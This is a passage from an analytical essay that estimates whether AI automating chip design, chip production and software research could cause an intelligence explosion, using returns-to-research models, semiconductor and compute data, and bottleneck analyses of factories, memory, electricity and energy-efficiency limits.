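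Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same condition and traces the model to Charles Jones's 1995 work. (Ord defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β, but it must also exceed 1.) An explosion can therefore occur even as ideas get harder to find, but only if the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

### Returns to research in semiconductors

Density grew by 35% a year and research effort by 6.8%, so r for semiconductors was about 5. Density doubled more than 21 times while effort doubled about four times. Bloom and colleagues report this result as β, which they calculate by assuming that λ is 1 and dividing the 7% annual fall in productivity by the 35% growth in density. This gives a β of 0.2, whose inverse is 5. Both calculations use the same data, so their agreement confirms the algebra but isn't independent evidence.

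The choice of firms changes r without bringing it near 1:

| R&D included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth in effort per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Weighted by semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Broad count, conglomerates at reduced weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

For r to be as low as 1, research effort would have had to grow as fast as density, which rose about three-million-fold. Research effort rose only 18-fold, though Thorstad calls the increases in labour and capital behind Moore's law "astronomical".

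Bloom and colleagues explain that research productivity in chips fell so fast because chip density grew quickly, not because diminishing returns were extreme. The annual fall in productivity is β multiplied by the technology's growth rate, so even a small β produced a large fall. Companies kept adding researchers because demand for better chips made it worthwhile. For the American economy as a whole, β is 3.4, which means an r of about 0.3. For corn yields, it is between 4.5 and 7.2, depending on which research counts. In both cases, progress would slow if the population of AI researchers grew only in proportion to the technology.

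With the semiconductor values of λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the feedback loop would make each doubling of density take 57% as long as the last. If the first doubling took two years, density would reach infinity in under five years. This calculation should not be read as a forecast, because it assumes that AI has already replaced every researcher, that the supply of AI researchers rises in step with density, and that nothing else holds the industry back.

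Sceptics are right that steady progress in chips depends on a constantly growing research effort. On the same values, if that effort stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to about 3.4 years after a decade and 4.8 years after two decades. *Draft for comment*, an essay on how to read the economists' findings, notes that harder ideas don't by themselves imply stagnation. The usual case for an intelligence explosion is that AI would supply the growing effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which urges governments to prepare for one, accepts that diminishing returns work against it and names computer hardware as an example. The falling productivity of chip research does not rule out acceleration if AI can replace the researchers.

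### Whether denser chips mean more research

The calculation assumes that AI research effort rises in proportion to chip density, and Thorstad's objection about intelligence applies to this assumption. He notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but that it would be odd to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, as Felten saw in chess.

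Someone who expects an explosion can reply that R measures the amount of research work, which can grow without any researcher becoming cleverer. A company with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of the same AI system. Ord writes the AI workforce as computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, and points out that this kind of growth would be a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. It would still accelerate chip research if the AI systems were good enough to do it.

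Research effort might not rise in proportion to the number of copies, but with r at 5, growth can still accelerate. Suppose effort rises only as A^φ, where φ is less than 1. The model then gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λφ−β), which rises with A as long as φ is greater than 1/r. For semiconductors this threshold is 0.2, at which doubling chip density would increase research effort by just 15%.

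A logarithmic relationship like those in Thompson's survey would eventually fall below any such threshold, because each doubling of computing power adds the same amount to a growing total. The dispute therefore depends on whether useful research grows with the number of AI researchers or with a measure of ability more like a chess rating. Copies of an AI researcher can divide a thousand experiments among themselves, but they help less when progress requires an idea that none of them is capable of having.

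Transistor density is also an imperfect measure of how many AI researchers a company can afford. If transistors have stopped getting cheaper, fitting more of them onto a chip no longer makes computing cheaper by itself. Price-performance has still kept growing about as fast as density did, partly because of specialised circuits and lower precision. But the data on research effort stop in 2014 and describe an industry that made much of its progress by shrinking transistors, so they are weak evidence about how much research is needed to keep price-performance growing by other means.

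### Equipment that AI researchers would still need

Chip research requires expensive machines, materials and clean-room time as well as people, because engineers test a new manufacturing process by running wafers through it. Bloom and colleagues converted whole R&D budgets into an equivalent number of researchers, so their 18-fold increase includes these other inputs. An AI system that replaced the engineers would replace only some of the inputs included in that increase.

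How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can make up for a lack of equipment. Suppose research effort combines labour L and equipment K as R = L^a · K^(1−a), where a is labour's share of the cost. If AI labour grows in proportion to density A while equipment stays fixed, effort rises as A^a. Acceleration then requires a to exceed 1/r, so with r at 5, labour must account for more than a fifth of the research budget. This result holds only if better planning and simulation can replace test wafers as easily as the formula assumes.

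But if some experiments can't be hurried or avoided, research faces the same kind of limit as a program running on many cores. In Thorstad's example, only nine-tenths of a process can be sped up, so the whole can run at most ten times as fast. If the same limit applied to chip research, with the semiconductor β of 0.2, a tenfold rise in effective effort would raise the growth rate tenfold at first, and rising difficulty would then reduce it. Density could increase 100,000-fold in about 13 years before growth returned to its original rate. This would not be runaway growth, because the rate would fall after the initial jump.

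Factories are a separate constraint, and R&D budgets don't cover most of their cost. A better chip design adds no AI researchers until someone has manufactured the chips, and Thorstad points out that new plants cost billions of dollars. The time manufacturing takes affects the shape of the growth as well as its speed. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time each round of the feedback loop takes shrinks towards zero. If each round took at least a fixed number of months, growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but it wouldn't reach infinity in five years or any other finite time.

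### How far past returns can carry

An explosion would also expand research much faster than the chip industry ever has. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 partly because effort grew gradually over four decades, and they accept that duplication could be a problem if research doubled in a single year. The threshold for accelerating growth depends on λ as well as β. If β stays at 0.2 and a sudden influx of AI researchers duplicates so much work that λ falls below 0.2, growth will not accelerate. With λ at 0.2, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 15%. That seems low for researchers who can share everything they learn, but no chip company has expanded research fast enough to test it.

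The form of the equation is uncertain too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an alternative in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, and ideas don't get harder to find. If the number of researchers rises in proportion to the technology, this gives dA/dt proportional to A log A. Ord shows that this produces doubly exponential growth, which accelerates forever but never becomes infinite. Effort doubled only about four times in the historical data, which is too few to distinguish reliably between formulas like these.

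Another weakness is that chip makers benefit from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, which their own budgets don't include. Bloom and colleagues note that these spillovers would make chip research look more productive, so they can't explain the decline in its productivity. But they would weaken the inference about AI, because they would inflate r. If outside discoveries supplied half of the growth in density, r for the industry's own research would be about 2.5, not 5. That would still allow acceleration, but with less margin for other problems.

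Physical limits could remove the remaining room for growth. The model treats β as constant, but research should get harder more quickly as a technology nears its limits. Thorstad argues that transistors are close to their limits because the best have a diameter "only ten times that of a typical atom". He also cites forecasters who expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it already has.

His comparison with atoms exaggerates how close the limit is. The source he cites for it describes a "5-nanometre" generation, which is a name rather than a measurement, and reports memory cells covering 0.021 square micrometres. A standard memory cell has six transistors, so each takes up a square about 59 nanometres wide, or a few hundred atoms across. However, some layers within a transistor are far thinner, and leakage and heat have already ended the rise in clock speeds.

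Some of the slowdown may already be visible. Since 2017, the number of transistors per piece of silicon in Nvidia's leading AI chips has doubled only about every three years, a continuous growth rate of 23% a year. If research effort has kept growing at its old pace, r for that measure is now about 3.4. At that pace of effort, r would fall to 1 only if growth in the transistor count slowed to 6.8% a year, a doubling every ten years.

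Thorstad's most general criticism also applies to the semiconductor record. The philosopher David Chalmers argued for an explosion partly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, to show that a modest difference in ability can lead to large differences in the machines people design. Thorstad replies that one favourable moment in the history of computing can't show that high returns will last through many rounds of self-improvement. The semiconductor record is much better evidence, since it covers 43 years and more than 21 doublings of density. But it comes from a period when transistors had plenty of room to shrink, and an explosion would depend on the returns to research after much of that room had gone.

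## Whether AI could speed up chip design and chip production

Past returns to chip research were high enough for growth in computing power to accelerate if AI took over the research. The speed of that acceleration would depend on how long it takes to turn a design into working chips, and its extent would depend on factories, electricity and physical limits.

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought describe two hardware feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips by doing the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the supply of chips by building more chip factories and power plants. Davidson and colleagues think either loop could accelerate on its own, although both would start more gradually than a software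 loop. They estimate that software and hardware improvements together could raise effective computing power, which also counts better algorithms, by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits.

### From a chip design to working chips

One turn of the chip technology loop has five stages:

1. *Design.* Engineers decide what the chip should do, write its logic as code, check the code for errors and arrange the circuits on the silicon. A leading chip usually takes two years or more, and companies overlap their projects so that they can release chips more often.
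2. *Tape-out.* The engineers send the finished layout to the factory, which makes the masks that print it onto silicon.
3. *Testing.* The factory spends several months making a first batch, and the engineers test it. A serious error sends them back to the layout.
4. *Volume production.* Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic (the silicon that does the calculations) about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and package it with memory about 8 weeks before.
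5. *Installation.* Data centres need roughly another one or two quarters to put the chips to work.

Google's TPU chips show how long the later stages can take. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a paper by Google researchers, dates the tape-out of three generations to August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. Google offered them to cloud customers in August 2023, December 2023 and December 2024, which was 36, 27 and 26 months after tape-out. Google may have used the chips itself before renting them out, so the time from tape-out to first use may have been shorter.

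AI can help most with chip design. If design takes two years and everything after it takes another two, an AI that designed chips instantly would only halve the total time. Better simulation could also catch errors before the first batch is made, but each wafer still has to go through hundreds of printing, etching and cleaning steps. Moving to smaller transistors takes longer still, because factories need new equipment to make them.

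### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

AI already helps design the chips that AI runs on. Google's AlphaChip does macro placement, which means positioning a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays. Poor placement lengthens wires, which wastes power and delays signals. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time and learns by trial and error from a score called the proxy cost, which combines estimates of wire length, component density and wiring congestion.

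AlphaChip's developers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced chip layouts at least as good as those of human experts in under six hours. According to *That Chip Has Sailed*, Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in TPU v5p, 25 in Trillium (TPU v6e) and 7 in its Axion processors. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

Independent tests have been much less favourable. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), since revised to cover Google's newer releases, compared AlphaChip with human experts, a commercial tool from Cadence and simulated annealing. Annealing is a decades-old method that tries random changes and keeps those that improve the layout's score and, early on, some that don't. The table shows the results for three processor designs in a 12-nanometre technology, using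 the version of AlphaChip that Google had pre-trained on TPU blocks.

| Design | Wire length: AlphaChip | Annealing | Commercial tool | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| BlackParrot | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| MemPool Group | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

AlphaChip took 37 to 90 hours on eight GPUs and 576 processor threads. Simulated annealing took 9 to 11 hours on 80 threads, and a commercial tool took less than 75 minutes on eight threads.

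Google's researchers had objected that an earlier round of these tests skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, perhaps stopped training too soon and relied on old manufacturing technologies. Cheng and colleagues then used Google's pre-trained model, more computing power, twice as many training iterations and additional 7-nanometre designs, and reached the same conclusion. They also found a likely reason for the weak results. Among 30 good layouts, the proxy cost correlated only weakly with the finished chip's power use and hardly at all with its signal timing, so AlphaChip can improve its score without improving the chip.

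The dispute isn't fully settled. As of November 2025, Google had not released all its data and code, so outsiders could not repeat the original experiments. Cheng and colleagues wanted to test the original claim, so they left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with another placement method. Google's growing use of AlphaChip shows that its engineers find the layouts good enough to manufacture, but not that other tools would have done worse.

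The size of the possible gain matters more for the feedback loop than who is right. In the three tests, the commercial tool's layouts used between 1% and 8% less power than AlphaChip's. At the recent pace of improvement in energy efficiency, an 8% reduction equals about four months of progress.

Other reported gains also apply to parts of a chip. Nvidia said in 2022 that a learning system had designed an adder circuit 25% smaller than an equally fast one from a commercial tool, and that its H100 generation contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent built on language models, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. These are real improvements, but a faster loop would require AI to shorten the design of a whole chip, and none of the reports measures how much it does.

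A lack of trust can also delay adoption. *That Chip Has Sailed* reports that the TPU team took a long time to accept AlphaChip's layouts, even after it was beating human experts on the chosen metrics, because mistakes in a chip are so expensive. Better AI would not automatically shorten that delay, although a record of successful chips might.

### From a new factory to more factories

The production loop starts with a chip factory. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, needs two to three years to build one, and its chief executive says "there are no shortcuts", according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. The manufacturer then has to install and adjust the machines and raise the share of chips that work. The first finished chips leave the factory about four months after production starts.

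Developers can build data centres at the same time. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof goes on for fitting out the building and installing the racks. Its dates are approximate, because permits and satellite images show progress only now and then. Power plants need planning even further ahead. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, says Google has already paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. (Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry.)

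If the factory and the data centre are built at the same time, one round of the loop takes roughly three years. For additions of computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each round would have to add about 16 times as much as the one before. Chips that improve by 49% a year would supply a factor of 3.3 over three years. The remaining factor of nearly five would have to come from more factories or from capacity that now makes other products.

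A simple model shows how strongly delays limit growth. Suppose x is the capacity of the factories, each unit of capacity starts g new units a year, and each new unit opens after a delay of τ years. Then

dx/dt = g · x(t − τ)

and capacity settles into exponential growth at a continuous rate s, where

s = g · exp(−sτ)

With no delay, s equals g. With a fixed delay, raising g increases s by less and less, because the capacity building new capacity is always what existed τ years earlier. The table gives the factor by which capacity grows each year.

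| New units started per unit each year (g) | Two-year delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 14 |

With a two-year delay, growth would rise only from 1.5-fold to 3-fold a year even if factories could start ten times as much construction. Cutting the delay to six months would raise growth almost as much as a fourfold rise in g. So for this loop to run away, AI would have to keep shortening construction or keep raising g ever faster. Robots can't yet build a chip factory without people. Current construction times reflect what human builders can do, so they don't establish the physical minimum. Supporters of the production loop can reasonably expect the delays to shrink, but nobody has shown how far.

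### Packaging and memory shortages

AI companies currently want more chips than manufacturers can make. Epoch AI examined advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging that joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring as inputs to these chips. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of both HBM and this packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic.

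Packaging was the tightest constraint from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. It grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. The total computing power of chips sold grew faster in both years, partly because each packaged wafer carried more computing power.

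As packaging constraints eased, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as its H200. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The three companies that make HBM have sold nearly all they can produce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

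By the spring of 2026, the price of renting an H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, had risen by around 30% since November, according to Hindustan Times. AI chips normally lose value as better ones appear, but customers who couldn't get newer chips rented old ones. The chip shortage has also spread to CPUs, because AI agents rely on them to coordinate their work. Morgan Stanley estimates that agent systems need one CPU for every GPU, compared with one for every twelve GPUs for chatbots.

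The suppliers could have invested more. Between 2024 and 2026, the five hyperscalers tripled their capital expenditure (73% a year), while about 50 of the largest suppliers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and cooling equipment increased theirs by half (22% a year). TSMC planned to spend about $55 billion in 2026, 34% more than the year before, but its investment has fallen from about half of its sales in 2022 to a third.

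Money is available to expand chip production. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have paid for TSMC's last three years of capital expenditure, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix. But suppliers hold back because a factory takes years to build and demand might fall before it opens. Smarter AI could help them forecast demand, but it can't remove the risk of an idle factory.

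### Lithography and electricity towards 2030

Logic wafers were easier to get in 2025 because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for them, but eventually there will be no more wafers to bid away. If AI's use of logic wafers grew 70% a year, as spending on AI chips does, its share of production would rise from 12% in 2025 to 100% in 2029. New factories would delay that a little, but after that point the AI industry could expand only as fast as chip production.

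Chipmaking depends in turn on lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme-ultraviolet light. Its sales of these machines fell from 53 in 2023 to 44 in 2024, the first two years of the AI boom. Patel expects ASML to be the biggest constraint on AI computing power by 2030, which fits the dates in the wafer calculation. Each machine contains parts from many specialised suppliers, which would all have to expand too.

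Patel doesn't expect electricity to hold back the United States. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. American power plants generate about 500 gigawatts on average, so that would be 4–6% of the total. The country can probably supply that much, but if demand then doubled every year, it would equal all of today's generation by about 2032.

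Local problems with power costs and project approval arise sooner. Quartz (2026) reports that data centres added an estimated $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–2026 in PJM, the electricity market that stretches from Illinois to North Carolina. Average household bills in western Maryland were expected to rise by $18 a month. By one count in Hindustan Times, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. AI can design better transformers and turbines, but counties still have to approve their installation.

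### The physical limit on energy efficiency

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

An H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. That is about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. No ordinary chip could close the whole gap, though, because each operation involves many bits and has to be reliable.

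Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how much of it engineers could close with the kind of transistor that nearly all chips use today (CMOS). They start with a 4-bit operation and add up two costs:

- *Switching transistors.* Heat can flip a bit at random, so each switch needs more energy than Landauer's minimum. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules, or roughly 10 to 350 times the minimum. They assume 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.
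- *Charging wires.* This cost equals the wires' capacitance per metre, times their average length, times their number, times the voltage squared. Capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007. Shorter wires and lower voltages could still save a lot, but below about 0.1 volts the circuits would probably make too many errors.

Ho and colleagues ignore leakage because newer transistor shapes have greatly reduced it. Drawing values at random from these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the limit at about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

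A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. At one doubling every 2.6 years, chips would reach the limit about 20 years after the H100's release, in the early 2040s. One standard deviation either way gives a range from a gain of about 40-fold, reached in 14 years, to about 1,000-fold, reached in 26. If AI made each doubling take 20% less time than the last, chips would reach the same 207-fold limit in about 11 years instead of 20.

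*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that computers would reach Landauer's limit in 15 to 60 years, based on the old doubling time of 1.57 years for energy efficiency. At 2.6 years per doubling, the same doublings, about 10 to 38 of them, would take 25 to 99 years. The pessimistic end of the range assumes that every transistor on a chip discards a bit at every step.

Reversible computing offers a possible way past both estimates. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer destroys information. A circuit whose inputs can always be reconstructed from its outputs can in principle recover most of its energy instead of releasing it as heat. No leading AI chip works this way so far, and Ho and colleagues exclude such circuits because they would require substantially redesigning the chip. Someone who expects an explosion could answer that a large population of AI researchers would be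 well suited to that redesign.

Energy costs also limit price-performance. Ho and colleagues calculate that electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000 over five years, a tenth of the chip's price. If a chip with the same speed and power use cost a tenth as much, its electricity would cost as much as the chip itself. Further cuts in chip prices would then save buyers less and less unless chips also became more energy-efficient.

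These figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing power could grow with ordinary chips. According to Epoch AI, AI hardware worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. If it draws 30 gigawatts, the world's entire electricity supply of about 3,500 gigawatts is 117 times as much. Multiplying that by 207 gives about 24,000-fold growth, or a little over four orders of magnitude, which would take 11 years at 2.5-fold a year. The 20 to 30 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues describe would therefore have to come mostly from better software, new kinds of computing and far more energy.

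### How late acceleration would show up in hardware data

Sales figures would show faster chip design only after a long delay. Suppose AI cut design time from two years to one in January 2027, while the later stages still took two years. A chip begun that month would tape out in January 2028 and reach customers in January 2030, three years after the change. It would arrive a year earlier than it would have before, but one early chip could be luck. Analysts would need to see several generations of chips to tell whether the time between releases was shrinking, which could take until the mid-2030s.

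If AI sped up chip design, the effect would appear in tape-out dates, when finished designs are sent for manufacturing, two years before it appeared in sales. The best early evidence for the chip technology loop would be the time from a project's start to its tape-out and the number of engineers who worked on it, but companies rarely publish either.

Faster construction would be easier to spot. Epoch AI uses satellite images to date land clearing, roofs and cooling equipment at data centres, so a site becomes visible long before it reaches full capacity. If AI and robots were speeding up the work, the time from cleared land to working chips would fall from one site to the next. A rise in the number of sites would not be enough to show this, because higher spending also produces more sites.

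Rising sales of AI chips could also wrongly suggest that AI is speeding up chip production. In 2025 those chips used only about an eighth of the world's advanced logic capacity, so manufacturers could make roughly eight times as many by giving up chips for phones and PCs, provided they had enough memory and packaging. That shift might sharply raise the growth rate of AI computing power without any new factories or help from AI. Total wafer output, including wafers for other products, is a better indicator.

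Rental prices provide a quicker but less certain check. If AI were rapidly making chips easier to produce, the price of renting an older chip should fall, unless demand grew even faster. H100 rental prices rose in early 2026, which shows that supply was not keeping up with demand but doesn't rule out progress in production.

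## Whether AI could accelerate without more hardware

Faster chip design would appear in hardware data only after a delay, and software improvements might not appear at all. If a better algorithm does a job with a third of the operations, the same chip does three times as much useful work with no change in its FLOP/s, price or power. AI systems that improved their own software could therefore start an intelligence explosion on existing chips, which is the main objection to drawing reassurance from hardware charts.

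If the world stopped adding chips but software became three times as efficient every year, effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as chips, would double every 7.6 months. That is slightly faster than the pace at which additions of AI computing power have doubled since 2024.

### How fast software improves

The usual measure of software progress is how fast the computing power needed for a fixed result falls. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares four estimates, converted here to yearly gains:

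| Fixed result | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model to a given performance | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training a model to classify images | Results on the ImageNet test | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | Prices of running open models, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
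| Training a language model, counting only gains that are the same at every scale | Historical designs, retrained | 1.1-fold | none given |

(The interval for the science questions is 90%, and the two above it are 95%.)

The estimate for science questions concerns inference, which matters most here because it determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open models, whose prices should stay close to costs because any company can host them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year from better software.

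Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. At a constant cost per test, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast. Developers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep increasing the computing power used for each answer without running fewer models, so some of the recent progress would be hard to repeat.

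Other estimates vary far more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for the early, most data-heavy stage of training, with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The newsletter's best guess, including later training stages, is about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Public data are scarce, and tests become too easy within a few years, so analysts often fit a trend to a handful of AI models, and a few of these fits imply gains of 30,000-fold a year. More elaborate statistical models can also be inaccurate. One was based on the assumption that every company had equally good software at any given date, and Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

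Most estimates are also too low because they leave out much of the improvement in later training stages, such as those that teach models to reason. But developers can tune models to do well on tests, which can inflate the estimates.

If software became ten times as efficient each year, it would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain so large a gain. Epoch AI suspects that better training data account for much of it. In distillation, for instance, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities while using 3% of its training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. Distillation could let a company run many more AI researchers on the same chips, but it doesn't by itself make those researchers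 more capable than the model they learned from.

### The software intelligence explosion

For Forethought, Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Tom Houlden have modelled a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI. Their discoveries make AI more efficient, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which make further discoveries. The cycle can continue without new hardware. Anson Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe the possible result as several years of AI progress compressed into one.

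The growth equation is the same as for chips, except that A now stands for software efficiency, so progress again accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the continuous growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of staff, 0.86, gives an r of 1.07. The next table compares this with estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Ege Erdil and colleagues.

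| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

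Most of the central estimates of r are only slightly above 1, and most of the ranges extend below it. The semiconductor record gave an r of about 5, so the software loop has much less margin above 1 than the chip loop, although each of its rounds would be far quicker.

A small change in r makes a big difference to the outcome. Suppose software efficiency now triples every year, and AI then replaces human researchers and at first makes progress five times as fast. The first doubling would take 1.5 months. With λ at 1 (no duplicated research) and r at 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and software becomes 1,000 times as efficient in under ten months. The same gain would take more than six years at today's rate, and less than four months with r at 3.6. With r at 0.4, progress soon slows: the first three doublings take a year and a half, and the fourth takes almost three years.

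Davidson and Houlden's upper limit on software is much less certain than these calculations suggest. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson says he asked people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the guesses. He accepts that the true uncertainty is far wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

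One estimate of that limit extrapolates the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. The extrapolation implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, explains his doubts about the estimate in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a recorded discussion with Davidson. The formula comes from experiments on language models, and nobody has tested it on anything like that brain.

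The Forethought model starts when AI can already do all the research. Tadepalli instead assumes that AI can do a growing share of it, which adds a second condition. AI must learn new tasks fast enough, as well as need less computing power for each one. If it learns too slowly, the tasks that still need people slow the rest. If it learns new tasks but doesn't need less computing power, the company has to spread the same chips over more of them. Tadepalli estimated how fast AI takes over tasks from the growing length of the software tasks it can complete. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw on noisy historical data.

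Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about its growth mattered more than everything else combined. The lowest estimate of software progress, 1.1-fold a year, would give an r of only 0.1. Epoch's guess of tenfold, which is for training rather than inference, would give 2.7. Researchers can't yet measure software progress well enough to say whether r exceeds 1.

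### Research labour and computing power

Even a very large number of AI systems doing research would need chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats running experiments, running AI and training new models as separate uses of computing power, any of which could become a bottleneck. If the stock of chips is fixed, these uses also compete, because a chip that is running an AI researcher can't be used at the same time to test that researcher's ideas.

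Estimates of r also depend on whether they count the computing power used for experiments. AI companies have been increasing their computing power even faster than their staff. Tadepalli cites a calculation that counts both as research inputs and puts their combined growth rate at about 1.15. Dividing the same 0.92 by that figure lowers r from 1.07 to 0.8. By this calculation, some of the progress attributed to researchers came from the chips they used.

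Economists describe how two inputs work together with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use

R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here R is research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of computing power to labour by about σ%.

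Suppose γ is ½ and K, L and R all start at 1. AI then raises research labour tenfold while the number of chips stays fixed.

- With easy substitution (σ = 2), the exponent (σ−1)/σ is ½, so R = (½ + ½√10)² = 4.3. Researchers can make up for the lack of chips by choosing and designing experiments better, so ten times the labour produces more than four times the effort.
- With hard substitution (σ = 0.5), the exponent is −1, so R = 1/(½ + ½ × 1/10) = 1.8. Most of the additional researchers are waiting for experiments to finish.

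The difference grows as more AI researchers join. The table includes a third, intermediate case.

| Increase in labour, chips fixed | Effort, σ = 2 | Effort, σ = 0.83 | Effort, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 30 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000-fold | 266 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | about 30 | 2.0 |

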